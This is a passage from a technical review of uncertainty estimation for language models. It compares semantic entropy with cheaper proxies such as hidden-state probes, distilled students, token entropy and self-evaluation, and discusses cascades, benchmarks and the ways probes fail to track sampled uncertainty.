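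The contrast suggests that the student mostly predicts what kind of answer a question calls for, such as a city or a chemical element, and predicts much less about which answer of that kind is right. Multiple-choice questions gave a similar result. On four-option MMLU questions, the option to which the student assigned the highest probability was correct 29% to 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The language models answered 36% to 55% of the same questions correctly without seeing the options.

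### Amortised semantic embedding uncertainty

Grewal and colleagues built a single-pass version of SEU, their average-similarity score for sampled answers. To "amortise" a calculation is to train a network to do it, so that the cost is spread over all later uses. They add a small network that reads the language model's representation of a text x and returns a Gaussian distribution q(z | x) over a hidden variable z, which stands for the meaning of the whole text. A second small network tries to reconstruct the text's embedding e from z. Training minimises

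$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(e \mid z)\big]$$

The first term pulls the distribution towards a standard Gaussian, and the second rewards values of z from which the network can reconstruct the embedding.

During generation, the method draws K values of z after every token. These draws take very little computation because they are only random vectors, not texts. The score is one minus the median, over all tokens t, of their average similarity:

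$$S_t = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{j<k} \cos(z_{t,j}, z_{t,k}), \qquad \text{score} = 1 - \mathrm{median}(S_1, \ldots, S_T)$$

A final step adjusts the score for the length of the answer.

If the reconstruction network were linear with fixed noise, the Gaussian that minimises the loss would have the same width for every text, and only its centre would move. The centre lies closer to zero when the text gives little indication of the final embedding, and vectors drawn around zero point in very different directions, so their similarity is low. This may be why Grewal and colleagues found the similarity score more robust than the entropy of the Gaussian, which depends only on its width. The explanation is only approximate because their reconstruction network isn't linear.

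The method was trained on TriviaQA and tested on NQ Open and Flan QA, two other sets of short questions. With all three language models, it detected errors better than the length-normalised token probabilities of one answer. It generally did worse than SEU from five sampled answers, although the two were comparable for Mistral-7B.

Unlike the other probes, the method fine-tunes the language model itself, so the answers may change along with the uncertainty scores. It also learns from embeddings of the training texts rather than from answers sampled from the model. The loss does not require the score to match the SEU of the model's own answers, so the score could be good at detection and still have low fidelity. The learned representation reflects meaning to some extent. "What is the capital of England?" and "What is the biggest city in the UK?" had a similarity of 1.00, while each had a similarity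 of 0.83 with a question about the capital of Australia.

### Probes for computer code

Code needs a different test of equivalence, because how similar two programs look doesn't reliably show whether they behave the same way. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) grouped sampled programs using symbolic execution, which analyses what a program does for whole classes of input. They computed semantic entropy over these groups and trained small neural networks to predict whether it was high or low, using the last three layers of three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters.

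The AUROC for predicting high entropy ranged from 0.62 to 0.89, about as wide a range as for ordinary questions. Reading the hidden state before the program worked better for the Llama model (0.89 against 0.75) but worse for the other two, so no position was consistently best.

The probes were less useful for predicting failure. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the correlation between the probe's score and passing the tests was −0.196 for Llama, −0.475 for Qwen and −0.416 for DeepSeek. Average token entropy did better than the probe for Llama (−0.416) but worse for Qwen (−0.234) and DeepSeek (−0.216). P(True) had correlations of up to 0.842, but in this study it is the share of sampled programs that pass the tests, so it does not come from the model's internal state.

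Rakasi and colleagues then used the probe to decide when a model should try again. As long as the score was above a threshold, the model wrote a new program, up to five attempts in all. On 31 HumanEval problems, this reduced the pass rate for all three models, from 39% to 29%, from 81% to 77% and from 61% to 58%. The last two reductions are one problem each. On 155 problems from the harder BigCodeBench, the pass rate fell by 3 to 4 percentage points for two models and rose by 6 for the weakest.

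The researchers blame the weak correlation with correctness, but the procedure would have a problem even with a perfect probe. Semantic entropy is a property of the prompt, so writing another program does not change it. A lower score after a new attempt reflects something in the new text, while the model remains as uncertain about the problem as before. The retry also replaces the model's most probable program with a randomly sampled one.

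Retrying until the program passed its tests raised the pass rate in every case, by 6 to 26 percentage points. Some increase was to be expected, because the same tests were used to measure success. Rakasi and colleagues suggest using a probe that needs little compute to decide which programs are worth testing, which would require a signal about the problem rather than about one attempt.

### Probes for search agents

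An agent usually passes on its decisions without its uncertainty about them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, give the example of an agent choosing among three search queries. It may prefer the first strongly, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, or only narrowly, with 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, but the search engine receives the same query in both cases. They argue that hidden states could carry the missing information to later steps.

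To test whether hidden states contain information about semantic entropy, they had a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters answer HotpotQA questions using web search. For each question, they sampled 20 complete runs, each consisting of a query, the search results and an answer. They grouped the final answers by meaning and divided the questions into those with high and low semantic entropy. They then trained logistic regressions and small neural networks to predict the class from hidden states at layers 7, 14 and 28. Both kinds of probe predicted the class well, and their predictions improved with depth. HotpotQA's difficulty ratings were a poor guide to uncertainty, since easy, medium and hard questions produced very similar numbers of distinct answers.

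The probe runs after the model receives the search results, which is too late to prevent a poor query. It also learns to predict a mixture of the model's uncertainty and variation in the search results. Shi and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how fragile the whole process is. A developer who wanted to know whether the model or the search caused the uncertainty would need to train the probe on a different target.

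The experiment also trains its probes on the agent's own runs. A probe trained on ordinary questions would save much more sampling if it worked for agents too. In their September 2026 survey, Lin and colleagues found no work that tests this. A separate literature search found only a related preprint, which uses hidden-state probes to stop agent runs early when they are likely to fail.

### Predicting distributions of numbers

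Numerical answers make the task simpler because the distance between two answers is their difference, which can be computed without an encoder or entailment checks. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers and tried to predict its distribution for the next one. Llama-2 writes numbers one digit at a time, so a number's size is unclear until the model stops adding digits. They tested whether the hidden state contains the size before the first digit appears.

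The probe reads the last eight layers at the final token of the series. One part predicts the power of ten, and another predicts the value relative to it. The probe got the power of ten right in more than 90% of cases. For series with values between −1 and 1, its mean squared error in predicting the average of the model's samples was 0.006, compared with 0.035 when the average of the series was used as the prediction.

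A second version predicts seven quantiles of the model's distribution, from 2.5% to 97.5%. It learns from 100 sampled numbers per series using the pinball loss. For a quantile level τ, a predicted value $\hat q$ and a sampled number y, the loss is

$$\ell_\tau(\hat q, y) = \max\big(\tau (y - \hat q),\; (1 - \tau)(\hat q - y)\big)$$

If τ is 0.75 and the prediction is 10, a sample of 14 gives a loss of 3 and a sample of 6 gives a loss of 1. The loss for predicting too low is three times the loss for predicting too high by the same amount, so the average loss is lowest when three-quarters of the samples lie below the prediction.

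The predicted spread, measured as the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles divided by the median, correlated strongly with the spread of the real samples. This correlation tests only how well the probes match the model's own uncertainty, since a model can be certain of a bad forecast. Piskorz and colleagues report that the probes also worked on series of other lengths and on real data, though they were somewhat less well calibrated on unfamiliar datasets. Training required about 6.6 million sampled numbers, 100 for each of about 66,000 series.

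### Uncertainty partway through an answer

Most of these probes use either the prompt or the finished answer, but a model's uncertainty can change in between. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) tracked how likely GPT-3.5 was to reach each possible final answer as it wrote each token. In many tasks the probabilities changed abruptly, and a single token could raise the model's confidence in one answer from low to high. A probe that uses only the end of such an answer may indicate high confidence, even though one different token could have led to a different answer.

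Amortised SEU estimates uncertainty at every token, but taking the median discards the order of the estimates. If they are high for the first 60 tokens and low for the last 40, the median is one of the high values, and it would be the same if the low values came first.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* measures these changes from the model's outputs, so it does not show whether hidden states could predict them. Training a probe to predict them would require sampling continuations from each position to get a separate target for it. Ten continuations from every token of a 200-token answer would add up to 2,000 for one training question.

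## Speed gained and accuracy lost in direct comparisons

Comparing accuracy fairly means running the methods on the same answers, but their requirements are easier to compare. The table lists what each method needs per question in addition to the answer the user sees, assuming that methods that use sampling draw ten answers.

| Method | Extra generations | Comparison calls | Training or tuning | Access to the model |
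|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | Up to 90 entailment checks | None | Text only |
| Dispersion of answer embeddings | 10 | 10 encoder passes | None | Text only, or hidden states |
| Noise injection | 10 | Depends on the score | Labelled questions to set the noise | Internal activations |
| Gradient score (SemGrad) | 0, but one backward pass | 0 | Paraphrases, once per model | Weights |
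| Layer drift, fixed formula | 0 | 0 | None | Hidden states |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0 | 0 | Sampled answers and entailment checks | Hidden states |
| Correctness probe | 0 | 0 | Answers marked right or wrong | Hidden states |
| Distilled student | 0 | 0 | Sampled answers and their embeddings | Hidden states |
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0 | None | Token probabilities |

Phillips and colleagues express the difference in computation with formulas. If passing one token through the model takes computation C, then drawing S answers of A tokens each to a prompt of P tokens takes about S(P + A)C, plus the entailment checks. A probe that reads only the prompt takes PC plus a negligible amount. With 32 samples, a 50-token prompt and 20-token answers, drawing the answers takes about 2,240 token passes, while the probe takes about 50.

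The ratio of 45 to 1 depends on how passes are counted. If the serving software caches the prompt, sampling takes only 50 + 32 × 20 = 690 passes. The model also needs the probe's 50 passes to answer the question anyway.

### Five methods on the same questions

Phillips and colleagues compared five methods on seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy and embedding dispersion used the same 32 answers per question. The two probes and the student used only a hidden state from the prompt.

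The table gives the mean AUROC over the seven models and, for TriviaQA, the mean area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, so this area is lower when a method flags many correct answers. Random scores would give an area of about 0.40, the models' average error rate.

| Method | TriviaQA, AUROC | MMLU, AUROC | TriviaQA, precision-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
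| Semantic entropy | 0.804 | 0.663 | 0.733 |
| Correctness probe | 0.771 | 0.679 | 0.673 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.759 | 0.628 | 0.651 |
| Distilled student | 0.708 | 0.623 | 0.607 |
| Dispersion of sampled embeddings | 0.699 | 0.647 | 0.558 |

On TriviaQA, replacing semantic entropy with its probe lowered the AUROC by 0.045, about 15% of semantic entropy's advantage over chance. The correctness probe's AUROC was 0.033 below that of semantic entropy, and the student's was 0.096 below. The gap between semantic entropy and its probe was larger in area under the precision-recall curve, at 0.082. Someone who has to review every flagged answer would therefore notice a greater loss than they would expect from the AUROC.

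The order was different on MMLU, where the correctness probe did best and the student did worst. The best method also depended on the model, with the correctness probe ahead for four of the seven and semantic entropy for the other three. The probe led by 0.074 with Qwen3-4B, and semantic entropy led by 0.041 with Llama-3.2-3B.

Dispersion seems a poor choice here because it needs all 32 answers and still scores below both probes on TriviaQA. Compressing each embedding to 16 numbers accounts for much of the loss, but even with 128 numbers, dispersion scored 0.047 below semantic entropy.

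These experiments include no score based on token probabilities, which would need neither samples nor training.

### Sixteen detectors on seventeen datasets

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) do include such scores in *OpenHalDet*, a broader benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using two Llama and two Qwen3 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. All the detectors scored the same answers, and those that needed samples shared the same five per question. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers as right or wrong, even for computer code. Detectors that needed training learned from 60% of each dataset, and 20% served as the test set.

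The table shows the AUROC averaged over the four models for six of the detectors. SelfCheckGPT-NLI checks the answer for contradictions with the samples. Self-evaluation shows the model its own answer and uses the probability the model assigns to that answer being false. SAPLMA is a small neural network trained on hidden states to recognise wrong answers.

| Detector | Question answering | Mathematics | Summaries | Code | Tool use | All 17 datasets |
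|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.615 | 0.556 | 0.531 | 0.615 | 0.601 | 0.599 |
| EigenScore | 0.614 | 0.724 | 0.521 | 0.665 | 0.641 | 0.624 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 0.672 | 0.717 | 0.631 | 0.584 | 0.640 | 0.655 |
| Perplexity | 0.703 | 0.714 | 0.579 | 0.609 | 0.769 | 0.682 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.727 | 0.787 | 0.612 | 0.680 | 0.685 | 0.698 |
| SAPLMA | 0.780 | 0.781 | 0.633 | 0.666 | 0.892 | 0.755 |

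SAPLMA had the highest average, helped by labelled examples from every dataset. Self-evaluation, which needs no labels, did slightly better than SAPLMA in mathematics and code. Perplexity beat semantic entropy overall by 0.083, although perplexity uses only one answer.

Semantic entropy did unusually badly in this benchmark. Its AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA was 0.709, while Phillips and colleagues measured 0.851 for the same model and dataset. They drew 32 samples instead of five, and the two studies used different graders.

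Another likely cause is how Li and colleagues weight the samples. They convert the log-likelihoods of whole answers directly into weights and describe no correction for length. If two long solutions have log-likelihoods of −40 and −50, the weights are 0.99995 and 0.00005. The entropy is then almost zero even if the solutions reach opposite conclusions. This would explain the AUROC of 0.556 in mathematics, where answers are long. SelfCheckGPT-NLI scored 0.717 with the same five samples, so the samples contained useful information.

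The benchmark also includes a detector named "Semantic Entropy Probe", but Li and colleagues trained it on correctness labels instead of entropies, so its results don't show how well a probe can replace semantic entropy. It was inconsistent as a correctness probe, scoring 0.778 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.622 with Qwen3-8B.

Access to hidden states did not guarantee better detection. With Llama-3.2-3B, the methods that read hidden states averaged 0.659, compared with 0.665 for those that used only output probabilities. Methods that generated several answers were consistently slower, and on question answering they were often only slightly more accurate.

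Small differences in these results deserve caution. No detector's average on any kind of task is below 0.5, although several detectors are close to chance and should sometimes fall below it. This would happen if the researchers had chosen each score's direction separately for each dataset, which would make weak detectors look better than they are. Some test sets were also tiny. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, every AUROC is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests only 64 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

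### When the benchmark supplies the answers

The gap between probes and sampling can look far larger when the models do not write the answers themselves. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets of 400 items. The models were quantized, with each weight stored in 4 bits, so they fitted on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

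Linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 across the 12 combinations of model and dataset. EigenScore, computed from ten samples, scored 0.433 to 0.529, and two measures of agreement among five samples scored 0.425 to 0.541.

These figures do not show how much accuracy sampling loses, because the datasets supplied both a right and a wrong answer to each prompt. The probe read the hidden state at the end of the supplied answer, while the sampled measures used only the prompt. A sampled measure therefore gives both answers the same score, apart from random variation, and its expected AUROC is 0.5. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch and expects sampling to do better when models generate their own answers.

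The probes' scores are probably too high as well. Aiersilan chose the best layer by its score on the test items. One dataset's 400 items are statements built from only 78 facts, so the probe may have seen many of the test facts in training. On HaluEval-QA, the entropy of the attention weights in the first layer alone separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. A signal that strong so early in the network may reflect differences in length or style.

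The study shows that hidden states still contain a readable signal when the weights are heavily compressed. A small neural network improved on the linear probe by at most 0.01, so a more complex detector would have brought little benefit. The accuracy lost through compression is unknown without results at full precision.

### Questions about images

The best use of extra computation also depends on how long the answers are. Seifi and colleagues compared semantic methods with single-answer scores on their twelve vision-language models, but did not test probes or embedding dispersion. The table gives the mean AUROC and the number of passes, including the one that generates the answer.

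| Method | Passes | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Self-evaluation | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy, 5 samples | 6 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
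| Kernel language entropy, 10 samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Token entropy nearly matched the best method on short answers but was close to chance on long ones, where a single token's entropy carries little information about the whole answer. Self-evaluation matched ten-sample semantic entropy on average and used two passes instead of eleven.

The pass counts understate the difference between these two methods. Self-evaluation reads a finished answer and produces one judgement, so its second pass is much shorter than a pass that generates a long answer. The count of eleven passes for semantic entropy also excludes the entailment checks, for which Seifi and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model.

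The AUROC of self-evaluation rose from 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters to 0.75 for those with 26 to 72 billion, while that of kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. Most of the comparisons between probes and sampling use models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they may understate how well self-evaluation compares with these methods on larger models.

Seifi and colleagues combined the low-compute methods in a router that uses token entropy for answers of up to five words and self-evaluation for longer ones. It averaged 0.74 with two passes, the same as kernel language entropy with eleven. A third pass asked the model to answer "UNKNOWN" when unsure, and flagging the questions where it did so raised the average to 0.79. The researchers designed the router after seeing which methods did best on the same datasets, so the gains may be smaller on others.

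Seifi and colleagues measured the share of questions a model could answer while keeping its error rate below 20%. For short answers, even the best single method allowed only 51%, whereas a perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 78%.

### Getting more from a few samples

The simplest way to reduce the computation a sampled measure needs is to draw fewer samples. In the experiments with images, going from ten samples to five lowered semantic entropy's average AUROC by 0.03. A better estimator might recover some of that loss.

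Small samples have a systematic error as well as a random one. They tend to miss rare meanings, so the entropy they give is too low on average. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, correct for this with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If $f_1$ of the meanings appear only once among n answers, the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is

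$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Coverage is the share of the probability that belongs to meanings already seen. The Chao–Shen estimator uses it to correct the entropy:

$$\hat H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\hat C \hat p_i \log(\hat C \hat p_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat C \hat p_i)^n}$$

Here k is the number of meanings seen and $\hat p_i$ is the share of answers with meaning i. Multiplying by $\hat C$ leaves some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance of seeing meaning i at least once, so dividing by it gives more weight to rare meanings.

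When ten answers split six, three and one, the coverage is 0.9 and the correction raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06 nats. The correction can also change which of two questions has the higher entropy. A split of five and five has an uncorrected entropy of 0.69, and a split of eight, one and one has 0.64. After correction, the first stays at 0.69 but the second rises to 1.00, because its two single answers suggest that more meanings exist.

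If every answer has a different meaning, the estimated coverage is zero and the formula fails. McCabe and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid that also estimates the number of meanings from the entailment probabilities between answers. They tested it with five models, treating semantic entropy from 100 samples as the true value. The table gives the mean squared error with ten samples, averaged over the models. POTATO is a small set of questions with many acceptable answers.

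| Dataset | Plain count | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

On BioASQ, the typical error fell from about 1.3 nats to 0.9. That is a large improvement, but 0.9 is still a large error when the maximum for ten answers is 2.30. The reference value is also an estimate and may be too low.

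The hybrid also detected wrong answers better than the other direct estimates of semantic entropy. Estimating only the number of possible meanings worked even better, and two such estimates ranked above all but one of the other text-only methods compared. They need no extra generations, although the hybrid requires entailment probabilities for every pair of answers.

Bayesian estimation starts from a prior, an assumption about how probability might be divided among meanings, and updates it after each answer. Suppose a question has four possible meanings, and the prior treats every division of probability among them as equally likely. The plain entropy is zero after either two or ten matching answers. The expected entropy under the Bayesian estimate falls from 1.03 nats after two to 0.66 after ten, so it reflects how much evidence there is for agreement.

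A system could use this to stop sampling once the estimate is precise enough and draw more samples for questions where it is not. The weakness is that the prior strongly influences the estimate when there are few samples. An estimate of 0.66 after ten identical answers is far too high for a model that nearly always answers correctly. The number of possible meanings is also rarely known in advance.

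Neither correction helps with wrong answers that the model repeats every time.

### Token probabilities from one answer

A proxy that needs hidden states or training should also outperform scores based on the token probabilities of a single answer, which most software can record without extra computation. Perplexity, one such score, did better than semantic entropy in the tests by Li and colleagues, but details of the calculation can make these scores look weaker than they are.

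Temperature is one of these details. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, their probabilities become 0.983 and 0.017 at temperature 0.1, and the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.09 nats. Seifi and colleagues generated their answers at temperature 0.1, and the entropy from that pass had an AUROC of 0.62 on short answers. Entropy from a second generation at temperature 1 had an AUROC of 0.75.

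The second generation is unnecessary for a one-token answer, because software can rescale the stored logits to temperature 1. In longer answers, choosing a different token changes all the later probabilities, so rescaling gives a different score from a new generation. Rescaling would still be worth testing as an alternative because it takes little compute.

Training on labels can also improve predictions based on token entropy. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) compared a hidden-state probe with an entropy baseline trained on the same labels. Both predicted whether irrelevant details affect a model's confidence, rather than whether its answers are wrong.

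In one physics problem, the task is to find an object's kinetic energy from its mass and speed, and the prompt also includes the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules in all four versions, but the probability it gave to that answer fell by a factor of 2.8 as the stated floor area rose from 10 to 80 square metres. Mishra and colleagues called a problem sensitive if the log-probability of the right answer fell by at least 0.5 nats between versions.

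Across 135 problems, the probe predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.727 for the trained entropy baseline. When Mishra and colleagues resampled the problems 10,000 times, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to +0.141, so the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. Determining whether a difference of 0.033 is real would take roughly ten times as many problems. The probe's score may also be slightly high because it came from the best of 28 layers.

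Results on other measures were mixed. The probe's predicted probabilities were slightly more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.204 against 0.214 for entropy. But when each method was set to wrongly flag 10% of the stable problems, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive ones and entropy missed 64%.

How useful the probe appeared depended heavily on the baseline. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt scored 0.651, and the probe would have seemed 0.11 better if that had been the only baseline. Mishra and colleagues recommend comparing probes with a trained uncertainty baseline on the same data. The five-method comparison by Phillips and colleagues would be more informative if it included such a baseline.

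### Sampling only the doubtful questions

A system can combine a probe with sampling in a cascade, where the probe scores every question and the system draws samples only when the score indicates uncertainty. If the probe alone is enough for 80% of questions and the rest get ten samples each, the average is 0.2 × 10 = 2 extra generations per question instead of ten.

The delay varies between users, which the average doesn't show. Four in five wait no longer than they would without sampling, and the rest wait for all ten samples.

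As long as the system sends the most doubtful 20% of questions to sampling, the probe's errors change which wrong answers get through but not the average. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. A perfect probe would send exactly those 200 to sampling. Now suppose the probe has an AUROC of 0.771, like the correctness probe on TriviaQA, and its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. It would still send 200 questions to sampling, but only about 95 of them would be ones the model got wrong. The other 105 or so wrong answers would reach users without a second check.

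A lower threshold sends more of the wrong answers to sampling, but it also sends many right ones, and the saving shrinks:

| Wrong answers sent to sampling | All questions sent to sampling | Average extra generations |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 20% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 49% | 4.9 |
| 90% | 65% | 6.5 |
| 95% | 77% | 7.7 |

Catching 90% of the wrong answers at the probe stage would therefore save only about a third of the extra generations. With an AUROC of 0.90, catching the same share would take 4.2 extra generations on average instead of 6.5.

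Sampling also misses some of the wrong answers that reach it. If it detects 70% of them, the cascade with two extra generations finds about 33% of all wrong answers, compared with 70% when every question gets ten samples. Combining the probe's score with the sampled measure can recover part of this loss, since the probe may catch some errors that the model repeats across samples.

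## When proxies stop tracking sampled uncertainty

A cascade depends on the proxy and the sampled measure identifying the same questions as uncertain. Their results can differ because the proxy is affected by something other than variation in the answers. But the sampled measure can also be wrong, and a proxy that matched it would then be wrong too.

### Familiar names and reliable answers

A model may process a name that appeared often in its training data differently from one that never appeared, regardless of what it then writes about the person. A proxy computed from the prompt could detect this familiarity and be mistaken for a measure of uncertainty. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested for this with four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Each prompt asked for one sentence about an athlete. Of the 126 athletes,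 42 were famous in Poland, 42 were real but obscure, and 42 were invented.

The proxy measures dispersion within one vector instead of across several answers. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron i in an MLP block at the prompt's last token, then

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is high when a few neurons carry most of the activity, and the entropy S is high when many share it. Four equally active neurons give an IPR of 0.25 and an S of 1.39, while a single active neuron gives an IPR of 1 and an S of 0. Both measures need only one pass over the prompt. The table compares the AUROC of the better of the two with that of semantic entropy from five samples. It also lists the number of famous athletes for whom all five answers passed a strict check.

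| Model | Famous or invented: dispersion | Famous or invented: semantic entropy | Famous or obscure: dispersion | Famous or obscure: semantic entropy | Fully correct, of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.778 | 0.989 | 0.831 | 0 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.759 | 0.994 | 0.833 | 2 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 0.711 | 1.000 | 0.926 | 10 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.832 | 0.971 | 0.932 | 19 |

Dispersion identified unfamiliar names almost perfectly, even in the smallest model, which answered nothing fully correctly. The comparison with obscure athletes matters because invented names might stand out only as odd strings of letters. The figures are slightly inflated because Brzezinka picked the best layer using the same athletes. Choosing the layer on half of the athletes and testing it on the other half gave an AUROC of 0.928 to 0.970 for invented names, still well above that of semantic entropy.

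Semantic entropy, the sampled measure, was worse at recognising unknown names, partly because the models often made up the same biography several times. In all four models, its average was lower for invented athletes than for obscure ones. For the 11-billion-parameter model, the average was 0.97 for invented athletes, 1.29 for obscure ones and 0.26 for famous ones.

Telling right answers from wrong ones about famous athletes was much harder. Where each class had at least eight athletes, dispersion had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.78, again at the best layer. Searching for the best layer can produce high scores by chance. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels of 84 athletes, one search in twenty reached about 0.70 or more, and chance scores are higher with only 42 athletes. High dispersion can therefore indicate that a name, such as the invented "Roman Lewandowicz", is unfamiliar to the model, but it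 gives little warning that the model is about to credit the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a championship he never won.

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.776 to 0.872 for correctness, and Brzezinka concludes that it wins where dispersion fails. But that figure covers all 126 athletes, while dispersion had to separate answers within the famous 42. The difference could explain the whole reversal. Suppose that every answer about an unfamiliar athlete counts as wrong. The 11-billion model then has 19 right answers, 23 wrong ones about famous athletes and 84 wrong ones about the rest. A score that separates famous from unfamiliar names 97% of the time, and orders the famous ones at random, would have an AUROC of

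$$\frac{84 \times 0.97 + 23 \times 0.5}{107} \approx 0.87$$

That equals semantic entropy's result for this model. A fair test would compare both scores on famous athletes alone.

The samples are small, and Brzezinka advises against interpreting differences below about 0.05. Nearly all the evidence also comes from one model family. Two Gemma-4 models given the same Polish prompts showed the pattern more weakly, with average AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.91 for recognising invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians.

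### A direction learned from supplied answers

Probes that learn from labels can fail for a different reason. Many, like Aiersilan's, train on pairs of right and wrong answers supplied by a dataset. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, examined what such probes learn. They subtracted the average hidden state of the right answers from that of the wrong ones to get a direction δ, then scored each answer by its position along δ.

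Across three models and three datasets, this one direction gave an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for a logistic regression on the complete hidden state. Removing δ from the hidden states reduced the detection AUROC to 0.499, which is about chance. Within the pairs, detection therefore requires δ, the difference between the two averages, and a more elaborate probe would improve little on a well-regularised linear one.

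The same direction did no better than chance on answers that a model wrote itself. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 817 TruthfulQA questions, its AUROC was 0.943 on the pairs and 0.477 on generated answers. The direction that separated right from wrong generated answers was nearly perpendicular to δ, with a cosine of −0.095.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose right answers centre on (0, 0), supplied wrong answers on (1, 0) and generated wrong answers on (0, 1). A probe trained on the pairs learns to use the first coordinate, which has the same average for generated right and wrong answers. It therefore performs at chance on generated answers, even though the second coordinate would separate them. The two kinds of wrong answer may differ because the supplied ones are often sentences the model would be unlikely to write. A probe can learn to detect unlikely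 text, which doesn't help it detect the model's own errors, because the model was likely to write those.

The drop from 0.943 to 0.477 somewhat exaggerates the effect of changing the answers, because the first figure appears to come from a full probe and the second from δ alone. δ alone scored 0.815 on TruthfulQA pairs for the base version of the Qwen model. The pilot also covers only one model, and Lee and colleagues don't report how well a probe trained on generated answers would do. The signal may lie in another direction or be much weaker.

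Directions also differ between datasets when every answer is supplied. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other sets of questions, where AUROC averaged over eight models ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. On a fourth set, HaluEval, the probes scored 0.18 to 0.47. Probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the hidden states contained a signal, but its direction was almost perpendicular to the one from TruthfulQA. A system using a score that far below chance would flag mostly right answers.

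Training on several datasets at once raised the AUROC on an unseen dataset to between 0.73 and 0.91 for five instruction-tuned models, but barely helped three small GPT-2 models, which stayed between 0.50 and 0.56.

In all these cases the failure comes from the probe. Semantic entropy doesn't rely on a learned direction, so it can't fail this way, and a semantic entropy probe at least trains on the model's own answers. Training on sampled answers doesn't remove the problem, though, since distilled student models also lost accuracy on new datasets. Moving a probe to another model can reduce accuracy even more, as it did for Alvarez and Baheri's student model.

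### Errors that a model repeats

TruthfulQA collects questions that invite common misconceptions. A measure based on sampled answers misses a misconception if the model repeats it in every sample. On this dataset, Cho and colleagues compared semantic entropy with token entropy, self-evaluation and a linear probe trained on correctness. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Model | Token entropy | Self-evaluation | Semantic entropy | Probe |
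|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The probe's advantage seems specific to misconceptions. On three ordinary datasets, self-evaluation with Qwen2-7B scored 0.93 to 0.95, while a detector that compares an answer's distance from the average right answer with its distance from the average wrong one scored 0.91 to 0.97.

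A probe that has learned to recognise misconceptions will give a high uncertainty score to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, even when every sampled answer is "Sydney" and semantic entropy is therefore zero. The probe then tracks semantic entropy less closely but detects wrong answers more accurately.

The size of the probe's advantage in actual use is uncertain, because the probe was again tested on supplied answers. As in Aiersilan's tests, that alone could keep semantic entropy near 0.5. Other evidence also suggests that semantic entropy is weak on these questions. It averaged only 0.631 in SemGrad's tests, where models wrote their own answers. But the probe's 0.94 has no similar support. In Lee and colleagues' pilot on the same dataset, the learned direction fell to chance on generated answers.

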